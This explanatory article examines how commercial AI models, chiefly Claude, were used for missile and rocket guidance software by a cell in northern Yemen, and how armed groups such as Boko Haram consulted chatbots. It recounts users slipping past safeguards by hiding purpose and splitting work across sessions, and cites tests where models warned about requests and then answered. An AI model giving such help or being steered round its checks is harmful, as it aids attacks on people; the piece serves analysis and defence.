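# Military and insurgent use of commercial AI for weapons guidance, and why the software is hard to control

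## What is guidance software, and how does commercial AI get into weapons?

Guidance software is the code that steers a missile, rocket, drone or bomb towards a chosen point. Engineers usually call it guidance, navigation and control software. For decades it came almost entirely from defence ministries and their contractors. Commercial artificial intelligence, meaning AI that companies sell or give away to the public, is now another source of such code and of other help with weapons. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the US company Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people in China, Russia and Yemen had used its AI model Claude to develop weapons software, or to gather intelligence and buy goods for weapons programmes. Claude is a general-purpose model for coding, analysis and conversation, and Anthropic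 did not build it for weapons.

### Guidance, navigation and control

Guidance, navigation and control have the same standard definitions for a space probe as for a missile. NASA's *Guidance, Navigation, and Control Technology Assessment for Future Planetary Science Missions* (2023) defines navigation as determining a vehicle's position, course and distance travelled. Guidance generates the commands that specify a path from the current location to a designated target. Control steers the vehicle so that it follows those commands and keeps pointing the right way. The University of Maryland's *Part 2*, a teaching page on spacecraft, compares the three functions to driving with a map app on a phone, where proposing a route is guidance, tracking the car is navigation, and turning at the junction is control.

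In flight, these jobs run in a loop many times a second. If a gust pushes a drone sideways, the navigation code registers the new position, the guidance code works out a corrected path, and the control code tilts the aircraft to follow it. A fault in any step can ruin the result. If the position estimate is wrong by a hundred metres, the drone will end up a hundred metres from where it should be, even with flawless steering.

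A human pilot watching a video feed can handle much of the guidance for a slow drone. Rockets move too fast for human reactions, so their makers have to automate guidance or leave the rockets unguided.

### Targeting and terminal guidance

Targeting is a separate activity that involves finding, identifying and locating what an attacker wants to hit, and it can take months before a launch. The US military describes the full sequence as "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", usually called the kill chain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Department of Defense's targeting manual, lists the steps from "find" to "engage". Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI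 models* (2026), a set of tests, explains the opening steps as an intelligence analyst would understand them. Finding means identifying a person, vehicle or facility and learning why it matters, and fixing means establishing where it is at a particular time.

An episode from the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how one of the two activities can succeed while the other fails. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts that at about 2 p.m. on April 7 someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. The bombs had hit the intended coordinates, but Saddam was not there, and US troops captured him alive that December.

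Terminal guidance is automatic steering in the last stretch before impact, after someone or something has chosen the target. It belongs to the "engage" step. The distinction between choosing a target and steering toward it matters legally and politically, because US policy on autonomous weapons depends on who chooses the target. In Directive 3000.09, DoD (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from a human operator. A weapon that homes in by itself on a target an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, so terminal guidance alone does not make a weapon autonomous under the US definition.

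Real weapons are harder to sort into these categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters unaided since the early 1990s. The Harpy arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon long before commercial AI was useful for weapons. Other systems could operate more independently than their owners allow. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the 2023 wording may change.

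### Why jamming makes automatic steering attractive

A remotely piloted drone typically relies on two kinds of radio signal. Satellite navigation, such as GPS, gives its position, and a separate link carries video to the pilot and commands back. An opponent can jam either one by drowning it in noise. An opponent can also spoof satellite navigation by broadcasting a false signal that makes the drone miscalculate its position.

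Automation can get around both problems. A drone without satellite signals can compare its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. Russia's Geran attack drones can now navigate this way, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). The pilot's link matters most in the last few hundred metres, where, according to Anthropic, the video may be jammed and the relative motion may be too fast for a person to steer. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the picture is still good, and the drone flies the rest without the link. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes Ukrainian crews who already work this way, flying by hand until the final stretch.

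But a drone that no longer needs its pilot's signal may also be unable to receive one when the pilot wants to call off the attack.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Whether an AI developer can stop its product from contributing to a weapon depends largely on where the product runs.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. The customer sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back, but never receives a copy of the model. The provider can inspect requests, refuse service to whole countries and close accounts. It can also run a classifier, a program that sorts requests or answers into allowed and suspect and often blocks the suspect ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company using these powers against customers engaged in weapons work, some of whom had disguised their location to get access. The provider can therefore cut off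 a customer who misuses the model, but only if it notices the misuse.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, are available for anyone to download. A person who has the weights can run the model on private hardware, without an internet connection or an account that someone could close. The developer's licence may forbid military use, but it gives the developer only a legal claim, with no technical way to prevent that use. Some companies also host open-weight models for paying customers and can monitor those customers, but anyone they turn away can download the same weights and run the model themselves.

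This would matter less if open-weight models were much worse than hosted ones, but the ones from Chinese developers that Anthropic tested typically performed between its mid-range Sonnet model and its stronger Mythos models. Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with those developers, which is a reason for some caution about the exact ranking, but less of a reason to doubt the company's concession that models well short of the best will have military applications.

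### Three ways into a weapon

Commercial AI can write a weapon's software, run on the weapon itself, or help the people who work with it. These uses differ in what control the developer gives up and who can still intervene.

**A coding assistant writes or tests the software.** The user describes what the code should do, the model drafts it, the user tests it and reports what went wrong, and the model revises it. Anthropic reproduced this cycle with a simulated quadcopter. The model under test wrote flight code, received the kind of test-flight data a human engineer would collect, and edited the code before the next attempt. It was allowed 12 or 15 launches, depending on the task. The resulting weapon need not contain any AI. When the tested models wrote code to follow a vehicle by camera, they all used conventional detection code rather than a trained vision model.

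A hosted model supplies code as text, and once the user has saved it, the provider cannot recall, alter or disable it. The provider can only refuse further help. Refusing can hinder a project while the code still fails its tests, but it has very little effect once the code passes them. Even before then, the user can take the unfinished code to another company's model or to a downloaded model that no provider controls.

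**A trained vision model runs on board.** A vision model is a program that has learned from example images to recognise objects such as vehicles or buildings. A weapons maker copies it onto a small computer in the drone and connects its output to the steering. This gives the maker a complete, working copy of the AI, which needs no internet connection because it is meant to keep working when signals fail. The developer may therefore never learn where the model has gone, and refusing further sales or updates doesn't disable copies already in use. Such software can also be stolen. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it.

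The weapon's operator is best placed to stop an onboard model during an attack, provided the design allows it and the radio link holds. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US drone that circles before diving onto its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the connection. In practice, operators flew them by hand until the final dive. The military using the weapon imposed that restraint, and no software developer could have done so from a distance.

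**A chatbot or agent helps with targeting, planning or troubleshooting.** An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as web search. The AI may be nowhere near the weapon when it sifts messages for a person of interest, looks for suppliers, or suggests why a launch failed. One user can easily combine this with coding help. Abraham reports in *Yemen weapons cell used Claude to develop missile software* that the cell in Anthropic's disclosure got help with both guidance systems and troubleshooting after a rocket test.

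To test targeting skills, Anthropic gave models simulated social media posts and asked them to identify which accounts belonged to the same person and who was worth watching. A typical sample was about 37,000 words long, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. One model, Mythos Preview, finished its assessment in about 11 minutes on average. It also located real outdoor photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres, and placed just under a quarter of them within one kilometre. These results are striking for surveillance, but the location estimates are much too coarse for aiming a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not closely reproduce the task of pinpointing a position on a battlefield in near-real time.

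The effect of closing a group's account on a hosted model depends on how long the information it provided stays useful. The location of a moving target is soon out of date, so a group that relies on the model for targeting needs continuing access, and closing its account disrupts that work immediately. An explanation of why a rocket veered off course remains useful for as long as the group builds that rocket, even after it loses access. If the model is open-weight and the group runs its own copy, the developer can't cut off access in either case.

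### What makes the software dual-use

Goods, knowledge and software are dual-use if they have both civilian and military uses. Guidance code is close to a pure example, because it mostly flies a vehicle accurately to a place.

Attack drones have civilian counterparts in delivery and survey drones, and the three tasks in Anthropic's weapons tests resemble work that civilian drones do. The first was to fly between set points in gusting wind while the GPS signal failed or misled. Survey drones face a milder version of this problem beside tall buildings, where satellite reception is poor. The second was to release a load so that it landed close to a mark, as a delivery drone does with a parcel. The third was to follow a vehicle by camera and hit it. Drones that film races also follow vehicles, though they keep their distance. Some spacecraft also close in on a target for civilian purposes. The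 University of Maryland describes spacecraft that chase and meet other objects for servicing or debris removal, when the object may be uncontrolled or even adversarial.

A programmer shown a few hundred lines of such code might therefore be unable to tell which kind of vehicle it was for. The evidence is mostly outside the code, in the payload, the destination and the customer's identity. Some code is obviously for a weapon, such as code for setting off a warhead, but a weapons maker can seek help with the flight software and keep that part private. Anthropic had the same difficulty in a case involving procurement for Russian defence customers. Each request for a price or a supplier seemed "individually mundane", and only the whole pattern looked like weapons procurement.

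### Why the expertise was scarce

Few groups could write this code, even though its parts are ordinary, because it is hard to make the parts work together on a real vehicle. According to Anthropic, a weapons engineer has to cope with problems such as wind and weather, variation between pieces of hardware, system delays, jamming, and targets that do not cooperate. Learning to handle all of these at once takes specialist training and many failed tests. People with that training were few and expensive to hire, and most could find legal work in aerospace or with a government.

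An armed group without such people had few options. It could fire unguided rockets, most of which would miss. It could find a state sponsor, as Hezbollah did in Iran, whose help largely explains why its drone programme advanced further than those of other groups. Or it could buy a consumer product with guidance built in. The Islamic State did this in the mid-2010s, fitting explosives to commercial drones that could already keep themselves steady in flight. But the manufacturer's software could not steer a drone onto a moving vehicle under jamming.

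The shortage of engineers thus happened to slow the spread of precise weapons, as did export laws and the cost of parts. It held back groups that had money, explosives and workshops but nobody who could write the code. A model that writes the code eases that constraint but not the others. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important limit for now.

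## What did weapons makers in Yemen do with Claude?

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published an account of a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and for missiles. Anthropic calls the group a "cell" and labels it GTG-87001. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's internal term for people it catches abusing AI. Anthropic does not give the members' names, number or employer.

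The report contains five other weapons cases, three from China and two from Russia. Anthropic chose its cases as the "most notable and novel" it had found, so they are a poor guide to how common such work is.

### The three programmes

The project that seems to have got furthest was a guided rocket. Its flight computer was a cheap, mass-produced type comparable to the electronics in a phone, and the cell planned to add terminal guidance. Even modest steering would widen the range of targets a small group could hope to hit.

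The cell was also working on a multi-stage ballistic missile, which burns its engines early in the flight, drops the empty stages and then coasts along an arc. Its stated goal was a range above 2,000 kilometres. Israel's main cities are roughly that far from northern Yemen, which is controlled by the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that was attacking Israel with missiles well before Anthropic's disclosure. But a goal stated to Claude is only evidence of ambition, since a missile's range depends heavily on its engines, propellant and structure.

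The remaining programme was a family of missile variants that Anthropic calls the "R2000" set. One variant was a hypersonic glide vehicle, a craft that a rocket carries up and releases, and that then glides and manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. Harisi (2026), in *Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons*, notes that this technology normally belongs to the world's most advanced militaries. Harisi calls the variants "proposed", which seems accurate, because finding out whether a glide vehicle can survive the extreme heat of flight takes special materials and test facilities as well as software. The rocket is the only one of these weapons that Anthropic reports the cell launching.

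### Claude in place of software engineers

The cell mainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can read and change a project's files and run programs on the user's computer. This lets it do much of a programmer's work without the user copying code back and forth. According to Anthropic, the cell used it "in place of human software engineers".

Claude helped the cell adapt an open-source autopilot, the kind of free software that flies many civilian drones, to the rocket's computer. It also wrote the software that controls the vehicle and estimates its position, adjusted the control settings, and ran a simulated flight. These tasks are a large part of what a guidance team does before a launch.

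The cell ran several instances of Claude at once, each a separate running copy of the model with its own conversation. One wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's code. Anthropic compares this to a lead engineer delegating to a small team. The reviewing instance could probably catch many mistakes, but all the instances came from the same company's models and may have missed some of the same errors. None of them could observe a real flight.

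It is hard to judge how far Claude replaced engineers. Anthropic says of its weapons-development cases as a group that the users already had access to the hardware and firmware involved, and expertise in both. Firmware is the software built into a device, so the Yemeni cell was probably not starting from nothing even on the software side. Somebody also had to divide up the work, give each instance its role and decide when the code was ready to fly. "In place of" could therefore mean that Claude did work the cell had nobody to do, or that it did the work faster and more cheaply than the people the cell already had.

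The misuse in the report, including the cell's, involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, apart from one unrelated case of illicit copying.

### Blocked requests and answered ones

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but not all. The cell hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose.

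"Many" could mean nine requests in ten or fewer than half. In the same report, Anthropic says Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but it gives no such rate for the Yemeni cell. A rate would help, but it would not settle how much the safeguards achieved, because the cell could have finished a blocked task some other way. A list of the pieces of software the cell never obtained would be more useful, and Anthropic's account does not include one.

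Anthropic says the cell completed work on fitting an autopilot to a new computer, estimating position and simulating a flight, which are all dual-use tasks. It is reasonable to guess that the requests that got through were for tasks like these, and that the blocked ones more often mentioned a missile or a target. Anthropic has since introduced new classifiers for weapons development.

### The rocket test

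The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members returned to Claude to try to work out why the test had failed. El Deeb (2026), in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic knows about the failure because they came back.

Anthropic learned of the launch from its users and inferred that it failed, so the company writes only that the test "appears to have failed". The inference is fairly strong, because people who want help with a fault have little reason to invent it and need to describe it accurately to get a useful answer. Still, a conversation about a launch is weaker evidence than wreckage or a video of the flight.

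Anthropic does not say what caused the failure, and the cause affects what the episode shows about AI. If the guidance code sent the rocket off course, the test suggests that Claude's work was poor, or at least that the cell could not check it well. If the motor burst or a connector came loose, the test shows almost nothing about the code. One failure would not mean that the programme was going badly either, because rocket engineers expect to lose test vehicles and learn from the losses. Abraham's news report on the case says the cell got help with troubleshooting after the test, but Anthropic writes only that the cell came back to Claude for that help.

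Anthropic also states that it has no evidence the cell succeeded in "fielding an operational device", but acknowledges that it had limited visibility into the overall programme. It could see the cell's use of Claude, but if the cell finished a weapon in a workshop or with another developer's model, Anthropic's records might not show it.

### The bans and the toolkit that survived them

Anthropic found the activity through its own investigations into suspected weapons work. It banned the accounts it associated with the cell and passed information to unnamed government and industry partners. Anthropic does not date the first request, the launch or the bans, so outsiders cannot tell whether it caught the cell in days or in months. The full report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

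By the time of the bans, the cell had built an offline simulation toolkit. Such a simulator lets engineers change the guidance code and see how a virtual rocket responds, without using up a real one. According to Anthropic, the toolkit needs neither Claude nor commercial engineering software such as MATLAB, which engineers commonly use for this work. Anthropic does not say who wrote the toolkit, but Claude may well have helped, since the cell was running flight simulations with it.

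This fits poorly with Anthropic's general description of its weapons-development cases. The company defines "disrupted" as banning every account it could link to an actor, "which shut down the whole operation". In Yemen, the bans ended the group's use of Claude through the accounts Anthropic could find, but not the weapons programme, because the members kept their toolkit, hardware and presumably any code they had saved.

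The bans probably did slow the cell, perhaps considerably, even if they didn't stop it. A simulator can show that a change makes the virtual rocket miss, but it can't suggest what to try next or write the code. The cell would need its own engineers or another model for that. A simulator is also useful only if it matches real flight closely, and the failed test may have been a sign that this one didn't. The bans themselves may not have lasted. In a biology case from the same report, an operator whose accounts Anthropic had banned was using Claude again within days.

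### Who ran the cell?

Anthropic identifies the cell only by its location, northern Yemen. Shalev (2026), in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*, points out that the word "Houthi" never appears in the report, although Shalev's own headline names the movement. Harisi's headline uses "Yemeni rebels". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Iran and Houthi rebels used Anthropic's Claude AI to target US warships* also says the Houthis used Claude to build hypersonic missiles, but Anthropic reported software work on a set of missiles that included one hypersonic variant. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) is more careful about naming the group and notes that the Houthis were on the offensive at the time. All of these stories take their facts about the cell from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm its account.

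El Deeb handled the question better, reporting that Anthropic had not identified the users and that the Houthis control the territory. That control is good circumstantial evidence of a link between the users and the movement. A group is unlikely to have developed three guided weapons and launched a rocket there without the Houthis' knowledge, and the Houthis are even less likely to have tolerated it from a group they did not trust. The cell might still have been a contractor, a university workshop seeking the movement's support, or a team with foreign advisers. Each would imply something different about how far the Houthi leadership has turned to commercial AI.

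The location is also somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic does not explain how it determined where the users were. Users in other cases disguised their location to get access to Claude. But people who do that normally pretend to be somewhere the company serves without suspicion, and few would choose northern Yemen.

The Houthis rejected the suggestion. Hazam al-Assad, a member of their political bureau, told the Associated Press it was "unreasonable and illogical" that they would rely on open sources to develop military capabilities. He said their forces had modern production capabilities and technology developed during the war with Saudi Arabia, and that they used all their weapons in self-defence. His argument that the movement doesn't need such help does not rule out that someone in its territory sought it.

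Al-Assad has an obvious interest in presenting the arsenal as home-made and advanced, and outside evidence partly contradicts this. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, writes that Houthi assembly depends on imported components "at every level". But that dependence also somewhat supports his reply. If Iran supplies the parts for proven missiles, it is unclear why the movement's main weapons engineers would be struggling with a phone-class computer and a chatbot.

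Smuggled supplies from Iran may have become less reliable, which might lead the movement to do more design work at home. The Stimson Center describes sustained bombardment of Bandar Abbas, the Iranian port where the smuggling route begins, and three interceptions of ships by Yemeni government forces in less than 20 days. The published facts also fit another explanation, that the cell was a side project and the established missile programme carried on elsewhere without using Claude.

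The defence journalist Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, called the disclosures a sign of what is to come. This judgement about the trend does not depend on who ran this cell.

### What investigators learn from hardware

Most of what the public knows about Houthi weapons comes from people who have handled them. Conflict Armament Research sends investigators to conflict zones to examine weapons and trace where the parts came from. Its *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* draws on more than 800 missile and drone components recovered from ships in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025.

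Conflict Armament Research's *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* describes parts for drones and other weapons hidden in a shipment of fertiliser. On August 3, 2024, the National Resistance Forces, a Yemeni force opposed to the Houthis, seized the trading vessel carrying the shipment to the Houthi-controlled port of Salif. That November, the organisation's investigators travelled to the port of Mokha and documented a sample of the cargo. They found evidence of what they describe as the first attempt by any non-state armed group to power uncrewed vehicles with hydrogen.

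A weapon's parts can help identify its supplier. The Jerusalem Post describes Conflict Armament Research's work on a June 2025 seizure, in which coded labels showed which missile each component belonged to. Investigators linked the components to at least a dozen weapon systems, ten of them missile types. In an earlier case, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Devices Found in Houthi Missiles, Drones Link Iran to Attacks*, investigators matched gyroscopes from Houthi drones with those from Iranian drones that had come down in Afghanistan and Iraq. Conflict Armament Research had found that type of gyroscope only in Iranian-made drones.

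United Nations experts have been cautious about using weapon parts to identify who is responsible. Levant News' *Yemen's Houthi militia in possession of new arms* covers a report by the panel that monitors the UN arms embargo. The panel found that some new Houthi weapons had "technical characteristics similar" to Iranian ones, but it did not say whether Iran's government had delivered them directly. Anthropic was similarly cautious when it located the weapons makers in "northern Yemen" but declined to call them "Houthi". Unlike the panel, which described the physical features behind its comparison, Anthropic has not published its evidence for the location.

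Evidence from seized hardware also comes through interested parties. The National (2026) reports that the National Resistance Forces led the 2025 interdictions, which included 750 tonnes of munitions and equipment. These forces are enemies of the Houthis, and they decide what investigators get to see. The evidence also has large gaps. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, which also relies on intercepted shipments, identifies four main supply channels but says many routes remain unknown. However, a second investigator can check the first report on a seized gyroscope by photographing the part, reading its serial number and asking the manufacturer who bought it.

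Anthropic's records can show what a group is trying to build, how it organises the work and what goes wrong, sometimes within hours of the event. Recovered weapon parts rarely show any of this, and investigators may get them only years after the design work, or not at all if the weapon never leaves the test range. But the records cannot confirm that a described rocket exists, and independent investigators cannot re-examine them unless Anthropic agrees.

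### How far can Anthropic's account be trusted?

Anthropic holds the conversations, and its account of the Yemen case summarises them without giving outsiders a way to check the summary. For other cases, the same report gives details of a kind that it doesn't give for Yemen. For a Russian espionage group, Anthropic names the malware, lists technical traces that defenders can search for, and cites a Microsoft report from July 2026 on the same method of theft. For a Russian drone team, it gives the number of linked accounts and the month the work began.

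Anthropic has reasonable grounds for not publishing more evidence. The conversations could help other rocket builders, and the cell might learn from detailed dates how Anthropic spotted it. Outsiders also have little to find for themselves, because weapons code on a private computer leaves no traces on a victim's network. Even so, the account is weaker without the missing evidence.

Anthropic also gains from the story. Catching a weapons cell advertises the monitoring that a hosted model allows, and the claim that Claude stood in for a team of missile programmers is uncomfortably flattering to the product. Shalev notes that on September 12, two days after the report came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI capabilities. The weapons cell in Yemen is a useful example for anyone making that argument.

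However, the disclosure embarrasses Anthropic. It had to admit that its product helped people build guided weapons in territory held by an Iran-backed movement, that its safeguards let some of their requests through, and that they already had a working simulator by the time it banned them. A company writing an advertisement might have left out at least the last of these. Anthropic had also told governments or other companies about the case, and exaggerating would be risky because they may have their own information.

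The account's restraint also makes it more credible. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group outright. In the Yemen case, the company did not name a culprit, although an easy and newsworthy one was available. It also reported that the test failed and did not claim that the cell had a usable weapon.

Anthropic's own records would show that the accounts existed, that the users asked for guidance code and got some of it, and that they came back to discuss a failed launch. These claims deserve a fair amount of trust, because inventing them would mean deceiving the partners Anthropic briefed, for a modest gain. The claim that Claude took the place of human engineers deserves more doubt. It depends partly on what the cell could have done without Claude, and so on the skills of people whom Anthropic knew only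 through their accounts.

Investigators could still test this account if they ever recovered one of the cell's rockets with its flight computer intact. They could try to extract the software and ask Anthropic to compare it with the code in its records. A match would tie the conversations to a real weapon, and the weapon's other parts might show who supplied it.

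## Which other armed groups have used commercial AI, and for what?

Public reporting describes only one armed group using commercial AI to write guidance software, a cell in northern Yemen that Anthropic labels GTG-87001. Reports on other groups concern bombs, battlefield tactics, captured weapons and propaganda. News stories often fail to distinguish these uses, and a reader who sees "AI", "drones" and "terrorists" in one paragraph can easily conclude that some group has drones that steer themselves.

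| Use | Who, according to public reports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance software | The cell in northern Yemen | Anthropic's summary of its own records |
| Targeting | Unnamed terrorist organisations | A researcher's general remarks, with no case described |
| Attack planning and tactics | Both factions of Boko Haram | Interviews with former members |
| Explosives | Boko Haram; an al-Qaeda-aligned cell in India | Interviews; a press report |
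| Building or arming drones | Boko Haram | Interviews, with nothing on steering |
| Propaganda | Islamic State and other jihadist groups | Material the groups put online |

### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed evidence comes from north-east Nigeria, where jihadists have fought the government since 2009. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who studies terrorism and technology, interviewed former members of Boko Haram and published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"* on July 10, 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people from the movement's two rival factions. These are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), which some news stories call Boko Haram.

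Until then, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), researchers had mostly worked from traces in internet forums and Telegram groups. Those traces were bound to make propaganda look like the main use, because groups publish their propaganda, while a question typed into a chatbot in a camp leaves nothing for outsiders to find.

The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They mentioned paid subscriptions and blocked accounts, which suggests that they mainly used hosted models. If so, the providers could in principle have seen the conversations.

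Foreign operatives, some linked to the Islamic State, began teaching selected Boko Haram commanders to use AI in about 2023. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a session where trainers known as "the white guys" coached dozens of members gathered around a big screen. A former commander said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo. Both factions later set up AI teams, which ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at five to 20 people each. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they sent their questions to a commander or the team, who consulted a chatbot and passed back the answer.

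Many of their questions were about routine parts of fighting. Former members described asking how to use and repair captured weapons, how to plan raids, and what had gone wrong in past ones. One recalled that the group used to send 200 fighters because it had that many, and that 60 of them were killed. He said the group learned from AI that it sometimes made more sense to send 20. A former JAS commander credited AI with making the faction's bombs more powerful. None of these uses involves guidance software.

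In one case, it is hard to judge how much a chatbot's advice helped ISWAP. After trenches stopped a motorcycle assault on an army base, the group's commanders asked a chatbot how riders could jump them, an idea they had got from a film, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) records that 18 fighters reportedly died practising the jump and eight mastered it. The database tentatively matches the assault that followed to one on the town of Kukawa on November 25, 2024. The Nigerian news story behind that match does not mention AI, and its headline reports a "decisive defeat" of Boko Haram. If the match is right, the riders crossed the trenches but still lost the battle.

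The interviews contain less about drones. ASIS reports that some former members had used AI to make better armed drones. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* more specifically describes fighters asking how to improve the explosives that a drone delivers. Neither account mentions software that steers the drone or recognises a target.

ASIS also quotes the study as saying that several AI-assisted improvements together "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks". But HSToday writes that the study does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The passage ASIS draws on concerns recruits with aviation knowledge and intelligence on airport security, which has little to do with raids on rural army bases. It may well illustrate how benefits could add up, so it would be unwise to cite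 it as a record of what Boko Haram did.

### How reliable are the interviews?

Anthropic had the conversations but could not be sure who was typing. Juelich knew who her interviewees were, but she relied on their memory of what the chatbots had told them and what happened next. A former commander may credit AI with an improvement that came from practice, better ingredients or the foreign trainers. Defectors may also be inclined to give a researcher a striking story.

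Still, people from two rival factions gave broadly similar accounts, and Juelich had been working on the movement for almost a decade. It is fairly convincing that both factions set up AI teams and consulted them often, but the claim that AI improved their bombs and raids is weaker. HSToday notes that the study does not measure how large any improvement was.

AI companies may be able to check some of the former members' statements against their own records. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes replies from OpenAI and Anthropic that describe their policies, safeguards and account bans. Neither company confirms or disputes the statements in those replies.

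The events are also fairly old. According to an AFP story carried by eNCA, the study covers use from 2023 through 2024, with one militant able to speak about 2025. Chow reports use as late as mid-2025. News reports differ on when the interviews took place. The Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026, while France 24 puts the most recent in mid-2025, perhaps confusing the interviews with the latest events the interviewees described. Either way, the fighters were using weaker models than those now on sale, with older safeguards. Former members said trained users could often get around refusals, but the study did not test whether they could do so today. The study may also understate how much a current model would help them.

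### Bomb plots and propaganda elsewhere

Evidence about other groups is thinner. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The finding comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. It concerns explosives rather than weapons guidance, and it does not establish that ChatGPT's answers helped the cell.

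*Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's account of its work in a journal from the US military academy at West Point, also reports more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. It counts a death if AI assisted anywhere in the plot, even if the attacker would have managed without it. The count isn't limited to armed groups. The organisation distinguishes a group directing its members to use AI from a lone person radicalising with a chatbot's encouragement, and it worries more about the lone person.

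How armed groups use AI for targeting is even less clear. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that terrorist organisations use AI for "operational assistance" such as surveillance, target selection and basic bomb-making guidance. Target selection might mean only asking a chatbot which buildings are busy at a certain hour. Her remarks do not describe a group using AI to locate a target precisely or to recognise one from the air.

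The use of AI for propaganda is much better documented. *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals* (Swindle, 2025) describes a report by the Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors extremist media. The institute found jihadists using chatbots and similar tools to expand their propaganda, recruitment and operations. "New era" is a strong phrase for this, since better videos and faster translation can help a group recruit but do not make its weapons more accurate.

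BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* describes a guide that one of the Islamic State's media arms issued in English and Arabic in April 2025, warning supporters about the privacy and security risks of AI tools. Yet by then, operatives from the same network had spent about two years teaching ISWAP to use commercial chatbots. The warning and the training are consistent if the leadership thinks trained teams with encrypted laptops can manage risks that ordinary supporters cannot.

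### What the tests of AI models measured

Tech Against Terrorism has also tested how AI models respond to requests a terrorist might make, and published the first results on July 1, 2026. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* describes the test as the first built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse.

The testers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, grouped these into broader categories, and drew prompts from 26 sub-categories. They put the prompts to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Each prompt was a single written question, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. In different versions of a request, the user stated an intention to cause harm, gave no particular purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

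In grading an answer, the testers considered both whether the model had complied and how much uplift it gave, which they defined as the margin between what the model supplied and what a person could assemble from public sources. To measure uplift, they had an AI agent run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person might find in a similar time, and compared that with the model's answer. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, they also considered accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

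About a third of the answers gave usable help. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. If none of the outright refusals helped, roughly one answer in ten partly complied but offered nothing beyond what a web search would find. Compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the purpose the user gave, though the technical content of the request stayed the same.

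In the test, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. This fits the accounts of the former Boko Haram members, whose questions about tactics and equipment would mostly have sounded less alarming than a question about a bomb. None of the headline figures is for guidance software, so the test gives little idea of how often the models would help with it.

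*Guardrails Under Test* calls every figure a lower bound because a real user would try again after a refusal. That is a fair point about how readily the models answer, but it is less persuasive about real-world danger, because even an answer more useful than a web search helps only someone with the materials and skill to act on it.

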